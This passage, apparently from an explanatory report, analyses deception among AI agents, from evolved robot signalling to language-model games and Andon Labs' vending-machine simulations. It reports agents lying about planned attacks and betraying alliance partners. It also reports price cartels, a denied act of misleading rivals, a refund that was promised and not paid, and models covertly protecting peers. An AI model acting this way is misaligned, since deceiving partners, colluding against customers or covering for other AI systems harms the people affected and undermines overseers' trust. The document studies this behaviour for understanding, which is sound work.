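This assumes that the partner always discovers hidden finds. If it might miss some, an agent must be more patient to stay honest. The threshold rises to 0.8 if the partner discovers half of them, and to about 0.89 if it discovers a quarter. The agent with a δ of 0.855, which shared the server reliably, would therefore be honest with the first partner but not with the second.

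### Robots that evolved to mislead

An agent can deceive others without planning to or having any idea of what they believe. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put groups of ten simulated robots in arenas that each had a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Robots could switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using it carried no penalty, but only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

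A small neural network with 30 connections, which were random at first, controlled each robot. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. In each of 500 generations, the researchers let one-fifth of the robots become parents and added random mutations. They ran four versions of the experiment, 20 times each. The robots in a group were either identical or unrelated, and the parents were either the best individual robots or all the robots from the best groups.

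In three of the four versions, the blue light helped the group find food. When the robots were identical and the best groups reproduced, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up mainly near the food, and others approached the light. In the other eight runs, robots lit up near the poison, and others mostly stayed away.

The exception was the version with unrelated robots and selection of the best individuals, where robots in every run tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots still approached the light, and the groups collected less food than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

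Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' attraction to blue light evolved before the deception. Early robots flashed at random, but they gathered around the food, so there was more blue light there and approaching it helped robots find food. Once robots relied on this cue, a robot could gain by flashing elsewhere and drawing competitors away. Two results support this account. Robots that the researchers forced to flash at random also evolved to approach the light, and in the main experiment the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the signal had become less reliable.

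*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes a later experiment in which robots competed for food and gave away its location by flashing at random. After about 500 generations, around 60% never lit up near the food and around 10% did so most of the time, according to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light, and another third avoided it. Some robots may have kept signalling because hiding the food matters less once fewer competitors follow the light. Staying dark is closer to withholding information than to lying, because it sends no false signal.

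In both experiments, the designers' choice of which robots competed with each other affected honesty more than anything inside a robot did. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* makes the similar point that robot swarms in general perform better when each robot's interest matches the group's. Rewarding agents as a team has the same effect in reinforcement learning.

### Betraying a partner, conspiring with one, and bluffing

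People use the word "deception" for at least three kinds of behaviour that have different consequences. One of two agents sharing a server might promise the other a turn on the processor and then lock it out. The two agents might instead agree to tell their operator that the server is down for maintenance, and use it together. Or one might pretend to have a strong hand in a card game against the other.

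Unlike betrayal, a conspiracy depends on cooperation, because the two agents can keep up the maintenance story only if neither tells the operator. Agents that are very trustworthy to each other can therefore be more dangerous to everyone else. The models that covertly protected their peers and the agents that agreed on minimum prices in Anthropic's market cooperated at the expense of outsiders.

In a card game, players know that the rules allow bluffing and can discount what they hear. A bluff therefore shows that an agent can mislead, but not that it would mislead a partner who expects the truth. The agents that wrote deceptive programs in open-source games had instructions that permitted deception, so those results have a similar limitation. Most experiments with language models share it to some degree.

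### Announcements that don't match actions

Language-model agents can announce an attack and then do something else. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, studied this with 20 GPT-5-mini agents in a game of up to 40 turns. Each agent owns industry and weapons and can attack one neighbour per turn. A better-armed attacker takes some of the victim's industry, and an agent with no industry left is eliminated. Polluting industry and weapons use up a shared natural stock, and if it reaches zero, everyone loses. The researchers falsely told the agents that they could restore the stock.

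Agents could tell their neighbours whom they intended to attack next, or that they intended no attack. An announcement counted as a lie if the agent's next action was different. Of about 18,700 announcements, 44% were lies when the prompt didn't give permission to lie and 65% were when it did. Most lies were empty threats or attacks on someone other than the named target. With permission, the share of announcements that named the wrong target doubled from 17% to 34%. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of announcements.

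The 44% probably overstates how much the agents deceived each other. Other agents act between the announcement and the attack, so the intended victim may have armed itself or already be out of the game. An agent that calls off its attack for either reason still counts as a liar. The researchers could have separated lies from changes of plan by having agents also record their intentions privately. If these private records were wrong nearly as often as the announcements, the 44% would be weak evidence of deception. The rise from 44% to 65% when agents were allowed to lie is better evidence, because permission to lie shouldn't make them change their plans more often, although they may have read it as a hint that they ought to lie.

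The low rate of broken peace promises is a share of all announcements, not of peace promises, so it could still include a fair number of betrayals if agents seldom promised peace. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned from their training data to fear retaliation. When agents could see how truthful each neighbour had been, they lied about as often overall but broke peace promises less often.

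Announcements affected survival more than fighting. In runs without announcements, agents attacked 303 times on average and 65% of them survived. With announcements, they attacked 334 times and 35% survived. But the share of runs in which every agent died fell from 40% to 7%, probably because the smaller number of survivors used less of the stock.

### Private deals among rivals

Private bargaining creates many of the opportunities for deception. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances they are free to break. Meta's system Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a language model with a planning module (*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026).

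In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a simpler game to study how newer models bargain. Four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two regions and can see only the territories it holds or borders. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, but deals aren't binding. It can also help another player by placing troops on that player's territory. The players ran on six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast.

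To measure deception, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to read each conversation and the private reasons written by the agent that started it. GPT-5.2 judged that this agent had deceived its partner in 20.2% of conversations on average, and in 31.2% when the agent was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7% of its agreements, compared with 70.2% for the mixture of models and 65.4% for the people who played. An agent can keep most of its promises while hiding what it wants. The researchers couldn't compare how often people and models deceived their partners, because the people wrote no private reasons.

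One game shows how an agent can mix honest help with lies. Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green. Yellow persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue to keep its support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

The researchers also added different instructions to the agents' prompts and ran 162 games with each.

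| Added instruction | Conversations with deception | Agreements kept | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 70.6% | 22.2% |
| Stay with one partner | 7.4% | 77.0% | 16.7% |
| Ask for more in negotiations | 30.3% | 63.9% | 30.9% |
| Seek military support | 22.9% | 69.6% | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 83.0% | 62.2% | 32.7% |

Agents that could deceive "when necessary" did so in most conversations. They won more games than agents without added instructions, but only about three more out of 162 than agents told to seek support, which deceived hardly more often than usual. The 83% deception rate may be somewhat inflated, because an agent told to deceive is more likely to mention deception in the private reasons that GPT-5.2 read.

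Agents with a single partner deceived much less, as the honesty example predicts. A regular partner has more chances to notice a lie and more future help to withhold. O'Neill and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated interaction makes agents more reliable. However, the researchers prompted these agents to return to their partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", which is close to an order to be loyal. They could have separated the effect of having one partner from the effect of this instruction by limiting each agent to one partner through the rules, without advising it how to treat that partner.

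The game also encourages deception, since its rules allow players to lie and the prompt calls the negotiation tool "collude". O'Neill and colleagues worry that a harmless-looking game is enough to make a model deceive in ways it would refuse to if asked directly. But a model has no reason to refuse to bluff in a game of conquest, so the result is worrying only if models fail to distinguish such games from real negotiations, which the experiment didn't test.

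### Talking one's way out of removal

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) makes an agent's survival depend directly on what others believe about it. The game imitates the television show *Survivor*. In each round, agents with random names talk in pairs, make speeches and then vote secretly to remove one player. Seven agents start, two remain after five rounds, and the eliminated players choose the winner. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. GPT-5.5 did best, winning 68 of its 152 games, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

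In a sample game, most players quickly formed pacts not to vote for each other. In the third round, a player called QSZX spared another, PXBB, because it believed they had such a pact. PXBB voted against QSZX that round, QSZX had to leave, and PXBB went on to win. PXBB may have betrayed QSZX, or it may have kept its promise vague enough to vote as it liked without saying anything false. It had told the others that its pacts were "guardrails", not a voting bloc. The second server agent was similarly vague, without saying anything false, when it called its job "short".

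The final vote gives players a reason to be honest, because an agent that lies throughout the five rounds is then judged by a jury that may include players it deceived. Players from the same developer as a finalist were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back that finalist than other players were, even though the names concealed which model was which. Agents may therefore favour others that reason or write as they do, even without agreeing to cooperate.

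Murphy doesn't report how often players deceived each other. The published logs contain private conversations, secret votes and the reasons agents gave for them, so researchers could count how often an agent broke a promise not to vote against a partner. They could also compare agents that had just narrowly escaped removal with agents that nobody had voted against.

### Vending machines and their customers

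Andon Labs tests how language models run a business over a long period. In its simulation, an agent manages a vending machine for a year and is scored on its bank balance at the end. The agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the "Arena" version, several agents sell at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs deliberately creates incentives for misconduct but tries not to force it, according to slides from its talk, published by AI Engineer (2026).

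Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to charge $3 for bottled water. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. The price agreement was cooperation at customers' expense, while the supplier advice deceived the rivals. Because an agent can do both in the same simulation, a single score for how "cooperative" it is would be misleading.

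According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, the model also promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". An agent near the end of a simulation would have another reason to skip refunds, since it no longer has to worry about losing customers, but the model cited money.

Newer models haven't been consistently more or less honest than older ones. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 turned down a price agreement because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had earlier given ethical reasons for behaving well, whereas Opus 4.8 seemed to do so to avoid punishment. If that reading is right, its honesty depends on its estimate of the chance of being caught, as in the example of the hidden finds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*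 reports that the later Claude Fable 5 returned to some of the old tactics. It invented a cheaper quote to pressure a supplier, and in Andon Labs' other business simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July 2026, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol hurt its partners and may have betrayed them, but it also ended the collusion, and customers paid less.

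Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model agreed to, since a model that makes more truces can break more. A broken truce is also deception only if the agent misled its partner about what it would do. The agent may have meant to keep the truce and changed its mind when sales fell. Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, which is a clearer sign of how it treated outsiders.

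These models may also have treated the business as a game. TechRadar notes that Opus 4.6 indicated it knew it was in a simulation, and Andon Labs suggests that a model can excuse misconduct if it thinks no real person will suffer. The Arena results therefore show what tactics the models can find when judged only on profit, but are weaker evidence of how they would treat real customers.

### Does the threat of elimination make agents lie more?

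A threat of elimination affects honesty much as it affects sharing the server. If the threat doesn't depend on what the agent does, it makes lying more attractive. For example, an agent with a patience of 0.95 reports its finds when the chance of another round is 0.8, but hides them when the chance is 0.65. If elimination is the punishment for lying, the threat encourages honesty.

In a game like Agent Island, a lie can itself help an agent stay in the game. Suppose a lie lowers the agent's risk of removal by 5 percentage points if the others believe it and raises it by 10 points if they see through it. Lying then improves the agent's chances as long as the others see through it less than a third of the time. This threshold doesn't depend on how much the agent values survival, so an agent that values it only slightly would tell the same lie as one that values it highly.

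A stronger wish to survive matters once an agent has some other reason not to lie, such as a reluctance learned in training. If the others see through the lie 20% of the time, lying lowers the agent's risk of removal by 2 percentage points overall. An agent whose reluctance lowers its payoff from lying by 0.1 would then lie only if it valued staying in the game at more than 5. The threat of elimination should therefore have its clearest effect on agents that would rather be honest, because it makes some lies valuable enough to outweigh that preference.

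None of the language-model experiments tested whether the threat of elimination leads agents to deceive. Agents could lose everything in every version of the sustainability game, opponents could conquer a player in every version of Cooperate to Compete, and every game of Agent Island removed five players. Without a version in which nobody can be eliminated, we can't tell how many of the lies came from the threat. Agents also deceived for money in Vending-Bench, which has no attacks or votes, but it is too different from the other games to serve as their control.

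One part of the sustainability experiment comes closer to testing whether a shared threat changes how often agents lie. The researchers told agents how much of the shared stock remained. Every run that started with a low stock ended in extinction, while none that started with a high stock did. Agents lied in 65% to 70% of announcements at both levels, so the threat had no obvious effect on lying. But the comparison had only five runs at each level, and all the agents had permission to lie. Also, a lie that protects an agent from its neighbours may do nothing to protect it from the collapse of the stock.

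The robots provide better evidence, although they had no wish to survive. In all four versions of the experiment, only one-fifth of the robots could become parents, so the pressure to do well was about equally strong. Misleading signals evolved only where unrelated robots competed as individuals. Strong pressure alone was therefore not enough to produce deception in this experiment, and it also mattered whether a robot could gain from another's failure.

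A suitable control for Agent Island would let players who lose a vote stay in the game but deduct the points they would have lost, on average, by being removed. Cancelling removals alone wouldn't be enough, because agents would then have more partners and a longer future, and both could change how often they lie. Another version could remove players by lottery. If agents lied more when votes decided who left than when a lottery did, they would probably be lying to stay in the game, not just because their time might be short.
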